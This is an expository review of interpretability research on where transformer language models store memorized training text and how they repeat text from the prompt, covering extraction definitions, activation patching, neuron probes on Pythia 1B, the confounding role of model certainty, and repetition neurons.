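# Locating memorization and repetition inside transformer language models

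## What memorization and repetition are, and what it means to locate them

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers with numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. A transformer can reproduce passages of its training data word for word, which is called memorization. This matters for privacy and copyright, and for testing models, because a recited answer looks like a reasoned one. A transformer can also copy text from earlier in the same prompt, which is called in-context repetition. Researchers have tried to find the parts of the network responsible for each.

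Memorization and repetition can lead to the same prediction. A model that has memorized the opening of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address predicts "seven" after "Four score and". If a prompt contains the meaningless string "copper lamp river seven violet" and, some lines later, "copper lamp river", the model can again predict "seven" by repeating the earlier text, even if the string never appeared in its training data.

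There is decent evidence that the first case is recall. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) uses the Address as one of the passages memorized by Pythia 1B, a small open model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates which training sequences most increased the probability of a given output. For a 52-billion-parameter model's continuation of the Address, the top-ranked sequence contains the same passage. For copying, *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) compares people with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Both predict a text about equally well the first time, but on the second presentation people improve somewhat while the model becomes nearly perfect.

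The output alone often doesn't show whether a model recalled a passage from training or copied it from the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an instruction-following model, to repeat passages from the prompt. They used 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model reproduced both sets at equal rates, so its success on the training passages was no evidence of memorization.

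### When a passage counts as memorized

Most of the localization studies adapt a definition from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token prefix *p* directly followed by *s*, and the model, given *p*, produces exactly *s* under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so a prompt always yields the same output. Under this definition, a memorized sequence is a training passage that the model completes word for word when given its opening tokens.

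How much text can be extracted depends heavily on *k*, the length of the prefix. Carlini and colleagues varied the prefix and always asked for a 50-token continuation. From a 6-billion-parameter model, they could extract 33% of their test sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. (Their sample deliberately over-represents duplicated text, so these are not shares of the whole training set.) Small changes of wording can matter as much as length. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), GPT-2 produces the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159", 799 digits when prompted with "pi is 3.14159", and 824 when the prompt mentions the number *e* first.

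Studies also define *k* differently. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) uses *k* for the length of both the prefix and the required continuation, so a larger *k* gives the model more context but also requires it to reproduce more text. The paper reports 5,590 memorized sequences for GPT-2-XL at *k* = 16 and 4,800 at *k* = 50. Because a larger *k* raises the count under one convention and lowers it under the other, counts from different papers can't be compared without checking how each defines *k*.

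An exact-match rule also discards near misses. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, instead scored memorization as the share of positions at which the generated token equals the true one, so 40 matches in a 50-token continuation give 0.8. Of about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts, 4,047 scored exactly 1 on GPT-Neo 125M. The score is still strict, because one inserted word shifts every later token out of place. Lasy and colleagues then shortened the prefixes until the model stopped reciting the text. In the entry on a Polish weightlifter, the training text has a full stop after "weightlifter", but the model predicts "who" when given the shortened prefix. If the full stop is supplied, the model's next token matches the training text again. The model had evidently not lost the rest of the passage, so starting a recitation is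 different from continuing one.

Greedy decoding can also produce very improbable text, because the most probable token at a given step may still have a low probability. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes a 50-token continuation whose first token has probability 0.99 and whose other 49 each have 0.01. Greedy decoding produces it every time, although random sampling would produce it with probability 9.9 × 10⁻⁹⁹. A passage can also be far more probable than chance would explain but still too improbable to appear in practice, so Cooper and colleagues separate memorized text from extractable text. By their test, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

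### Predictable text and known facts

A model can also continue a training passage correctly because the passage is easy to predict. To estimate how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

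Short continuations make false positives much more common. Cooper and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2 32B's training cutoff with matched passages from after it. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones, a false-positive rate equal to about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single match that turned out to be contamination. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) applies the same idea token by token, by subtracting a model's next-token accuracy on obscure books from its accuracy on famous ones. If the "memorized" group in a localization study contains much predictable text, a component that separates it from the non-memorized group may be responding to predictability.

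Factual knowledge also differs from a memorized sequence, which is tied to one wording. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", whose correct completion is "Rome". A model might well give the same answer to an Italian version of the prompt, perhaps using the same internal machinery. The distinction is not always sharp, since a recited biography contains facts, but a part of the network that supplies "Rome" need not be involved in reciting a speech.

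### The parts that researchers search

At each token position a transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on each position separately. Leaving out a normalization step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as

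$$h'_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell=h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Because every step is an addition, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and one can ask what each block put in.

The attention block consists of attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes three short vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. It weights the current and earlier positions by how well their keys match the current query, then adds their weighted values to the residual stream at the current position. Some heads, called induction heads, do the copying in the "copper lamp river" case.

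The feed-forward block computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$$

Here W₁ turns the residual vector into a longer list of numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function (such as one that sets negative values to zero), and W₂ turns the list back into a vector. Each entry in the list is a neuron. Its row in W₁ determines what activates it, and its column in W₂ determines what it adds to the residual stream. Some papers also use "neuron" for a single coordinate of the residual stream, which is a different thing.

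The matrices are weights, which stay fixed after training, whereas activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. The Gettysburg Address must therefore be in the weights somehow. The "copper lamp river" string exists only in the prompt and the activations, and the model repeats it using a general copying procedure in the weights.

The model uses the last residual vector to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts these logits into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, usually averaged over a text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

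Pythia-2.8B makes much more confident predictions when reciting memorized text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured an average gap of 8.79 between its top two logits, compared with 2.01 on other text. But common phrases and regular patterns also produce confident predictions, as Slonski points out in objecting to detection by loss. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave a comparison with equally predictable text to future work.

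### Four things "located" can mean

A paper that reports locating memorization in a component may be claiming that the component's activity correlates with recitation, that recitation fails without the component (necessity), that the component can cause recitation (sufficiency), or that the component's weights hold the memorized information (storage).

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) orders such claims by the evidence they need. Observing activations supports claims about association, but claims about effects require changing the activations. A property may be decodable from a layer because an earlier computation influences both the layer and the output. Claims about storage do not fit neatly into this ordering because they concern the weights, and changing an activation tests them only indirectly.

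An invented model makes the differences concrete. Suppose it completes "four score and" with "seven", and has these four parts:

- Head A carries information about the preceding words to the current position, in every text.
- Neuron B becomes active when that information is "four score" and the current token is "and". Its output weights raise the logit of "seven" enough to put it on top.
- Neuron C duplicates B.
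- Neuron D becomes active in solemn nineteenth-century prose, and its output weights are practically zero.

If the memorized samples are mostly old speeches and the comparison samples are news stories, D separates the two groups well, even though it has no effect on the output. A is necessary, since neither B nor C becomes active without it, but it is equally active in memorized and ordinary text, so correlating activity with memorization would not reveal it. B can produce "seven" by itself but is not necessary, because C remains when B is removed. B and C both store the link between the phrase and its continuation, but A stores none of it.

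Ranking single neurons by how well they separate memorized tokens from other tokens would put D first here. The ranking would probably also miss B, because B is active at one position in one speech and so barely changes an average over thousands of tokens. Slonski matched each memorized sample with an unmemorized one of similar style. Doing the same here would remove D's advantage but would not reveal A or B.

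### Ablation and activation patching

To test the causal claims, researchers intervene while the model runs. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts. Activation patching replaces it with the output that the same component produced on a different prompt. In both cases the effect of a set of components *S* on input *x* is

$$s_S(x)=M(f(x))-M(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h]}))$$

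where *f* is the model, *M* is a measure such as the logit of the correct token, and *h̃* is the replacement. Ablation removes everything that the component contributed, including its contribution to grammar or topic. Patching is more selective. Exchanging activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.

Patching can run in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Inserting activations from an altered prompt into the original run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour. Inserting activations from the original prompt into the altered run shows which components are enough to restore it. In the invented model, the first kind of patch finds A but misses B and C when they are patched one at a time, because each can compensate for the loss of the other. The second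 kind finds B and C.

Whether patching finds A depends on the altered prompt. With "red lamp and", restoring A's original output activates both neurons and brings back "seven", but with "red lamp but" it has no effect. Such a result is therefore established only for the prompt pairs tested. The successful patch also shows that a component can be enough to restore a continuation without storing any of it.

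Real networks contain substitutes like C. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components restored about 70% of what an ablation had removed, so a small effect does not prove that a component contributed nothing. Researchers therefore often test a whole circuit (a subgraph of heads, feed-forward blocks and connections) by replacing the activations outside it. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains; Lasy and colleagues required at least 85%. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

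Large effects can also be misleading. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads at random, the number of recited sequences at *k* = 16 fell from 5,590 to 140, but perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose from 10.08 to 146.82. The model had largely lost the ability to predict English, so the fall in recitation is no evidence of where the passages were. To count as evidence of location, an ablation result needs a check on ordinary text and a comparison with random removals of the same size.

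## Reading memorization from single neurons

Researchers using ablation or patching must alter the model and rerun it for every component they test. It takes much less computation to record activations while the model processes memorized and ordinary text, and look for a neuron whose values differ between the two. Slonski did this with Pythia 1B in a December 2024 preprint. He reports that one neuron distinguishes memorized tokens from others with 99% accuracy, and that probes trained on labels from another neuron reach 99.9%. These results are correlational, so their value depends on which texts he compared and how he labelled them.

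### Ranking neurons by Cohen's d

Slonski first collected 100 passages that Pythia 1B has memorized, including speeches, Bible verses, licences, nursery rhymes and song lyrics. He tested each by hand and kept those where the model gave the correct next tokens very high probability. He matched these with passages of similar style that the model had not memorized, such as lesser-known speeches to go with the famous ones.

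He then labelled the tokens by hand. If the model had memorized only part of a passage, he used only that part. Where the tokenizer splits a word, as in "gira" and "ffe", he used only the last piece, because finishing a half-written word involves a different mechanism. He took at most 100 tokens from any passage. This left 10,000 tokens, half of them memorized.

For every activation in the model, he computed Cohen's d:

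$$d=\frac{\bar x_{\text{mem}}-\bar x_{\text{other}}}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{mem}}^2+s_{\text{other}}^2}{2}}$$

Here x̄ is the average of a group and *s* without a subscript is the pooled standard deviation. Because both groups contain 5,000 tokens, *s*² is the mean of the two groups' variances. A d of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart, and Slonski counts a d of 1 or more as effective separation. Other statistics, such as the t-test, gave similar results. A larger proportion of MLP neurons passed this threshold than of any other kind of activation, and the best neuron in layer 10 classified the labelled tokens with 99% accuracy.

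A neuron can pass a threshold of 1 and still separate the two groups poorly. If its values follow a normal distribution with equal spread in each group, the best cutoff is halfway between the averages, d/2 standard deviations from each. The accuracy is then Φ(d/2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For d = 1 this is Φ(0.5), or 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. An accuracy of 99% needs a d of about 4.65. The number of neurons above the threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many could work as detectors.

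Slonski illustrates the separation with neuron 6181 in layer 10. Its values run from about −6 to 2, and memorized tokens fall below a boundary at −1.3. Pythia's nonlinearity, GELU, never outputs a value below about −0.17, so these must be the neuron's values before the nonlinearity. GELU turns an input of −6 into practically zero, so in strongly memorized text neuron 6181 adds almost nothing to the residual stream. It is therefore unlikely to store the next word of the Gettysburg Address, although its near-zero output could still matter to the computation.

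A search this large could turn up such a neuron by luck. Slonski's layers run from 0 to 15, and a neuron numbered 6181 implies at least 6,182 neurons in each layer, or 98,912 in all. The 10,000 tokens are also effectively a smaller sample, since they come from about 200 texts and tokens from the same text resemble each other.

However, a rough calculation rules out luck as the explanation for the separation in these texts. In the worst case, each text counts as only one observation, which gives 100 per group and a standard error of about 0.14 for d. The best of 100,000 uninformative neurons would then reach a d of around 0.6 by chance, far below 4.65. The 99% may still be somewhat too high, because Slonski describes no separate set of texts for scoring the neuron after selecting it. The calculation also can't show that memorization is what separates the texts.

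Even a very accurate neuron can produce many false alarms on ordinary text, where memorized tokens are much rarer than in a balanced test set. Suppose the neuron flags 99% of memorized tokens (its sensitivity) and passes over 99% of the others (its specificity). If 1% of 10,000 tokens are memorized, it flags 99 of the 100 memorized tokens and 99 of the other 9,900, so half of the flagged tokens are false alarms. If only 0.1% are memorized, about ten in eleven are false alarms.

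### Two million labels from one neuron

Slonski then automatically labeled a much larger body of text using neuron 1857 in layer 10, the most reliable in his tests. He ran Pythia 1B on 200,000 samples, or about 400 million tokens, from SlimPajama, a public text collection, excluding its GitHub portion. He counted a token as memorized only if it belonged to a run of at least ten tokens for which the neuron's value was in the memorized range. He applied the same rule in reverse to find non-memorized tokens, and ended with a million of each.

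The ten-token rule removes isolated false alarms. Ten in a row would almost never happen if they were independent, but they tend to come in runs, because a neuron that responds to the style of a website disclaimer will probably respond to the whole disclaimer.

Slonski used these labels to train linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, and probes with one hidden layer. The probes reached 99.9% accuracy, and accuracy was already very high at layer 3. This figure measures agreement with neuron 1857, not with any record of what Pythia memorized. He describes no search for the flagged passages in Pythia's training corpus, a different collection called the Pile.

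Near layer 10, such agreement is almost guaranteed. Apart from a normalization step, a neuron's input is a weighted sum of residual coordinates, so a linear probe that reads the same vector can reproduce the labels by learning the neuron's input weights. The ten-token rule makes the task easier by discarding unclear cases. The result at layer 3 is more interesting, since the model has not yet computed neuron 1857 at that point. But Slonski points out that the probes may have learned to recognize kinds of text. The memorized tokens came disproportionately from books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the others could come from any kind of text.

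He therefore also tested the probes on a curated set of memorized and non-memorized passages from the same kinds of source, and accuracy stayed near 100%. This is the best evidence in the preprint that the probes detect more than genre, but it is weaker because Slonski doesn't state whether these passages were different from the ones he used to find the neurons. He also still relied on the model's confidence to choose the passages, and the model may not be recalling some of those it predicts confidently. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) conclude in *Guess or Recall?* that language models guess a significant proportion of the samples that count as extractable.

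### When the score and the text disagree

Some of the sequences that the probes classified as memorized had an average loss above 2, which is odd for text that the model is supposed to know by heart. Slonski read 1,000 of them. In 79.2%, a few tokens with very high loss had raised the average. These were often templates that many websites share, with a different name or specification filled in each time, and he counts them as memorized. Another 10.6% were calls to action of the "Click here to" type and 7.4% were disclaimers. He doesn't consider these truly memorized, and he could not explain the remaining 2.8%. (Since he picked sequences with high loss, these percentages are not the probe's general error rate.)

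The original neurons had made the same mistakes, so the probes had inherited them. To reduce the errors, Slonski trained new probes with graded labels. Non-memorized tokens kept the label 0, and each memorized token received

$$\text{label}=\left(1-\frac{\min(\text{loss},2)}{2}\right)^2$$

A loss of 0 gives a label of 1, a loss of 1 gives 0.25, and a loss of 2 or more gives 0. The average score of the misclassified tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while the average for correctly classified memorized tokens fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. But the new labels depend partly on how well the model predicts each token (its loss), even though Slonski had introduced his method as an alternative to detecting memorization by loss.

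He also tried to fool the probe by putting a misleading sentence, or several other speeches, in front of speeches that Pythia had not memorized. The scores below run from 0 (not memorized) to 100 (memorized) and cover the first 20 usable tokens of each speech.

| Text placed before a non-memorized speech | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9 | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
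| "Here is a random text" | 56.2 | 15.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Five memorized speeches | 87.5 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |

Mentioning the Bible greatly raised the score in the early layers, and five memorized speeches kept it well above zero even at the last layer. The model's predictions hardly changed in either case, and the score typically dropped back to zero after the first 20 tokens. In the early layers, the score seems to reflect whether the text looks like the kind of text the model has memorized.

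Lowering the score was harder. Calling a memorized speech "a random text" or attributing it to the wrong source left the last-layer score at almost 99 and the loss at about 0.15. Inserting a full stop after every word made the model much worse at predicting the next word, but the probe still detected memorization, though less strongly. In one passage, the model normally predicts "blood" after "tears and" with near certainty. With a full stop before the missing word, it split its prediction evenly between "blood" and "sweat".

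These tests suggest that the probe responds when the model is processing a familiar or formulaic passage. This often coincides with recitation, which is why the probe's accuracy is so high, but its score can rise without any recitation and stay high when recitation partly fails.

### Certainty as the main confounder

The biggest problem with the ranking is how Slonski selected the texts. He kept the memorized passages because the model predicted them very confidently, and matched them with passages in a similar style that it presumably predicted less well. Matching by style removes genre differences but leaves a large difference in certainty. Any neuron that tracks certainty will therefore get a high d, even if it has nothing to do with recall.

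The top-ranked unit was of this kind. Residual coordinate 1668 was consistently the best at separating memorized from non-memorized tokens across the layers. From layer 4 onward its values are unusually large, and they are lower when the model is more certain of the next token. At layer 13, its correlation with the probability of the model's top prediction is about −0.7, so a linear relationship accounts for about half the variance. Its values are also low when the model copies from the context, completes a word or retrieves a fact. Slonski reads it as a general signal of certainty, which seems plausible.

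Coordinate 1668 may have another explanation. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that coordinates with extreme values in the last layer of several models, including Pythia-12B, push the model towards frequent words. Other coordinates can outweigh this push when a rarer word fits the context. If coordinate 1668 works similarly, low values would mean that the model is relying less on common words, and the link with certainty would be a side effect. But the paper also finds that most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, whereas coordinate 1668 stands out from layer 4, so it may well be something different.

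When choosing a neuron to label text, Slonski tried to control for certainty by adding samples in which the model repeats earlier text, retrieves a fact or follows a pattern, and marking them all as non-memorized. A neuron that tracked only certainty should have failed this test. The control is sensible, but he gives no figures for how neuron 1857 performed on these samples. In the templates with a few badly predicted tokens, the neuron's value stayed in the memorized range throughout, which is also some evidence against a pure certainty explanation. It is not conclusive, because a model can be confidently wrong when a template contains an unexpected name. A direct test would compare memorized tokens only with non-memorized tokens that the model predicts equally confidently.

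Other research shows how easily certainty could distort such a ranking. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues on entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last MLP layer that adjust confidence without favouring any particular token. They write to the residual stream in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. This makes the vector longer, and the final normalization step then scales the whole vector down. The logits move closer together and the model becomes less certain, but the order of the tokens stays nearly the same. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

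*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the predictions (their spread over possible tokens) by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The activity of a neuron like this could differ between recited and ordinary text even if the neuron stores no part of any passage. Slonski's neurons are in layer 10, so they are not entropy neurons of this last-layer type, but earlier layers can carry signals of certainty too. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in four newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, a small set of neurons carries information about confidence before the model starts its answer. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) finds that fewer neurons are active when a model is more certain. Neuron 6181, which is nearly off in memorized text, would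 also fit that pattern.

Certainty is also a poor guide to what the model owes to its training on a particular passage. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, give the example of a model that has memorized "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". The model is confident about "is", but so is any competent model, while only exposure to the sentence can explain confidence about the digits. They therefore compare the target model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question:

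$$\omega_t=\log\frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{reference}}(t)}$$

Here *P*(*t*) is a model's probability for the actual token at position *t*, given the tokens before it. The score is close to zero for "is" and large for the digits. To test the score, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each token's probability rose when its sequence was included in training, and tried to predict which tokens gained most. They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a token from the high-gain group scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores from a pair of Pythia-2.8B models predicted the gains in Pythia-6.9B with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.48 for predictions based on the target model's confidence.

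So the neurons that best track certainty need not be the ones that matter for exposure. When a model becomes certain might be more useful than how certain it is. *MemLens* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models settle on an answer in early layers when a mathematics problem has leaked into their training data, and otherwise gain confidence more gradually. Slonski's ranking treats each layer separately, so it would not directly detect such a difference.

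### Probes on passages they have never seen

No one appears to have directly replicated the Pythia 1B experiment. In the closest work, *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) test whether a probe trained on several memorized passages recognizes another one. Their main Pythia set has seven short texts, such as the opening of the MIT software licence and the dummy text "lorem ipsum". They wrote a paraphrase of each that the model does not reproduce, trained a linear probe on six of the original-paraphrase pairs, and tested it on the seventh. They repeated this so that each pair was held out once.

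A probe may also tell two texts apart by their wording. To estimate how much this contributes, Rupa and Andy trained other probes to distinguish one set of paraphrases from a second set, neither of which the model had memorized. They subtract the accuracy on this task from the accuracy on the main one:

$$g_\ell=A_\ell(\text{memorized, paraphrase})-A_\ell(\text{paraphrase, second paraphrase})$$

where *A* is accuracy on held-out texts at layer ℓ. For Pythia 1B, the difference averages 0.27 over the layers. Rupa and Andy obtained similar values for Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. This supports Slonski's finding that memorized passages have something in common inside the model, and extends it to other models.

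To check how much of that difference comes from memorization, Rupa and Andy repeated the test on a Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorized anything. The average difference was still 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model, so more than half of the effect did not depend on training. The two models diverged with depth, however. By the last layer, the difference had disappeared in the random model but was still 0.241 in the trained one. The deeper layers are therefore better evidence of memorization than the average.

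Wording also mattered a great deal. When Rupa and Andy compared memorized and control continuations that shared a prefix and had similar tokens, accuracy on held-out texts ranged from 59% to 73% across layers. This is well below the near-perfect accuracy in Slonski's preprint, although the models and texts are different.

They also checked membership directly on 30 passages from the Pile, most of them GitHub documents, and a probe reached 96.5% accuracy at its best layer. However, this comparison has the same weakness as Slonski's, because Pythia-70M predicted the memorized passages far better than the controls (98% of tokens correct versus 35%).

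Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a secret string until the model gave its tokens an average log-probability of −0.007, which corresponds to a probability of over 99%. The probe they had trained on naturally memorized text scored at or barely above chance on this string at every layer. This makes it less likely that the probe simply detects the model's certainty. It also means that a probe may work for famous texts and licences but miss text that a model learned by another route.

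### Suppressing recitation along the probe directions

Slonski argues that his probes identify features with a causal role. His evidence is an intervention that changes activations while the model runs. If *a* is a vector of activations and *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the new activations are

$$a'=a-\alpha\,(a\cdot\hat w)^2\,\hat w$$

The projection *a·ŵ* measures how far the activations point in the probe's direction, and α sets the strength of the correction. Because the projection is squared, the correction grows quickly with it. With α = 0.1, a projection of 1 falls only to 0.9, but a projection of 5 falls to 2.5. A square is never negative, so the correction always pushes the activations away from the memorized side. A projection of −5 becomes −7.5, and one of 20 overshoots zero and becomes −20. Removing the direction altogether would instead set every projection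 to zero.

Slonski applied the formula across many layers and types of activation, each with its own α. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best settings so far, searched for strengths that raised the loss on memorized passages to the level of non-memorized ones while leaving the latter unchanged. The result met both aims almost exactly. In the "I Have a Dream" speech, where the model would normally predict "nation" after "one day live in a", its leading guesses became "house" at 22% and "place" at 11%. The sentence remains sensible, so the intervention did not simply break the model. (The same method weakened in-context repetition but could not eliminate it.)

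This is much better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that pushing activations along these directions can suppress recitation with little damage to the comparison texts. But the algorithm searched for exactly this outcome, and Slonski does not report what it could achieve with random directions or with directions that track certainty. He also does not clearly separate the passages used to tune the strengths from those used to test the result. Most importantly, the intervention does not test neuron 6181 or neuron 1857, because each probe direction combines many activations and the changes affect much of the network at once. Testing whether either neuron matters for recitation would require switching off that neuron alone, and Slonski reports no such experiment.

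Rupa and Andy tried a simpler intervention on Pythia-70M and got a very different result. At layer 4 they removed the probe's direction entirely:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Their measure of memorization at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting the texts. Its average log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116, which lowers a typical token's probability by about 11%. Later layers also partly rebuilt the signal. Both results can be right, since Slonski used a larger model and intervened much more strongly in many places. Still, a direction that reveals memorization well at one layer can evidently have almost no effect on recitation there. Zhang and colleagues use one direction to decide when to intervene and another to change the prediction, because the two may differ.

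Slonski expects the general approach to carry over to other models, but he notes that the probes are specific to Pythia 1B and his data, mainly detect verbatim memorization, and may respond to processes other than memorization and repetition. He also cautions that a single neuron's value does not necessarily reflect how thoroughly the model has memorized a token. The same value can also mean different things for different words. Neuron 5422 in layer 11 separates memorized from non-memorized tokens, but its values for the word "the" form their own cluster.

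Other researchers have intervened on the neurons they selected. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) uses tasks on which a model can either reproduce a memorized answer or work one out, and shifts the neurons associated with each behaviour. On one task, this moved GPT-2 from memorization to generalization in 83.7% of cases, but in the opposite direction in only 35.8%. Such neurons can therefore have causal effects. The asymmetry would make sense if disrupting a memorized answer is easier than producing one, which also requires the stored content.

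Stored content may be very hard to see in an average. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studies models that have memorized wrong answers to some arithmetic problems, and replaces each neuron's activation with its value from before memorization. The models had stored the wrong answers by slightly altering neurons also used for ordinary addition. One neuron was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, except on a memorized problem, where its activation dropped. Such a neuron, like neuron B in the invented model, would probably not rank high by Cohen's d.

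## Neurons and sparse features that respond to repetition

Repetition is easier to label than memorization because a researcher only has to find an earlier copy of the passage in the same text. Identifying memorization requires either the training data or, as in Slonski's work, relying on the model's confidence. However, a neuron that becomes active during repetition may not help produce it, so the more useful studies also change the neurons and look at what the model then writes.

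### Ranking neurons by their change when a loop begins

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied texts in which a model repeatedly generates the same phrase, such as "I'm not sure if it's the right one for me". They collected 1,000 of these texts from each of four models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and the Japanese LLM-jp-3-1.8B. A text qualified if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They defined the start of the repetition as the point where the phrase appears for the second time.

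They averaged each neuron's activation over the 30 tokens before this point and the 30 tokens from it onward, and took the difference:

$$\Delta_n=\frac{1}{|X|\,r}\sum_{x\in X}\left(\sum_{m=s}^{s+r-1}f_n(x,m)-\sum_{m=s-r}^{s-1}f_n(x,m)\right)$$

Here *X* is the set of texts, *r* is 30, *s* is the position at which text *x* begins to repeat, and *fₙ*(*x*, *m*) is the activation of neuron *n* at position *m*. The neurons with the largest Δ are the repetition neurons. Each of the four models has between 172,032 and 327,680 neurons, only a few of which have a Δ far above the rest. In Gemma-2B, the activations of the top four repetition neurons keep rising as the repetition continues.

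Unlike Cohen's d, Δ ignores how much the activations vary. A neuron whose average activation rises from 2 to 3 gets a higher score than one whose average rises from 0.1 to 0.3, even if the first fluctuates too much to be a useful detector and the second separates the two groups perfectly. Δ is therefore a worse measure of how well a neuron detects repetition. It may be better for finding neurons that affect the output, because a neuron adds its activation times its output weights to the residual stream. But Δ ignores the size of those weights, and it misses any neuron that becomes less active during repetition.

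Δ also can't separate repetition from position or certainty. The second window is always later in the text, and a model is usually more certain of the next token once it is copying, so neurons that track either could rank highly. Measuring the same positions in texts that never repeat would help rule out position, but Hiraoka and Inui describe no such comparison.

In all four models, the last layer has the most neurons from the top 0.5% (about 1,500 neurons in Gemma-2B), with a second, smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle neurons detect the repeated pattern and the last-layer neurons make the model copy it. The two peaks in Gemma-2B barely change with the number of texts, or with the window length once it reaches 15 tokens. In the larger Gemma-7B, however, the repetition neurons are mainly in the last layer. Hiraoka and Inui's explanation is plausible,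 but the layer counts don't establish it. If activations are generally larger in the last layer, Δ would favour that layer anyway.

### Switching repetition neurons off and on

To test whether the neurons contribute to repetition, Hiraoka and Inui generated another 100 repetitive texts from each model. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero from the point where the original text had begun to repeat. This cut the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, and by up to 35% for Gemma-2B with the best settings. Setting random neurons to zero had less effect.

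In one case, Gemma-2B was listing features of a home and kept repeating "The driveway?". When the top 600 neurons (about 0.2% of the total) were turned off, it wrote the question once and continued with ordinary prose.

Hiraoka and Inui estimate from these results that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. Ablation can't reliably measure this share. The estimate would be too low if other components compensate for the ablated neurons, and too high if the neurons also perform other functions that repetition depends on. The 25% and 35% reductions are also the largest that Hiraoka and Inui found, and the effect was smaller in Gemma-7B than in Gemma-2B.

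Some evidence suggests that the neurons also have other functions. Switching them off moderately raised the English models' perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text, but by more than switching off random neurons did. Hiraoka and Inui call the increase acceptable because GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.34 on the same text, although the relevant comparison is with the same model before the neurons were switched off. The Japanese model became much worse at predicting English text even when they switched off fewer neurons. They suggest that repetition neurons may be specific to a language, which would mean that neurons involved in Japanese loops do something else in English.

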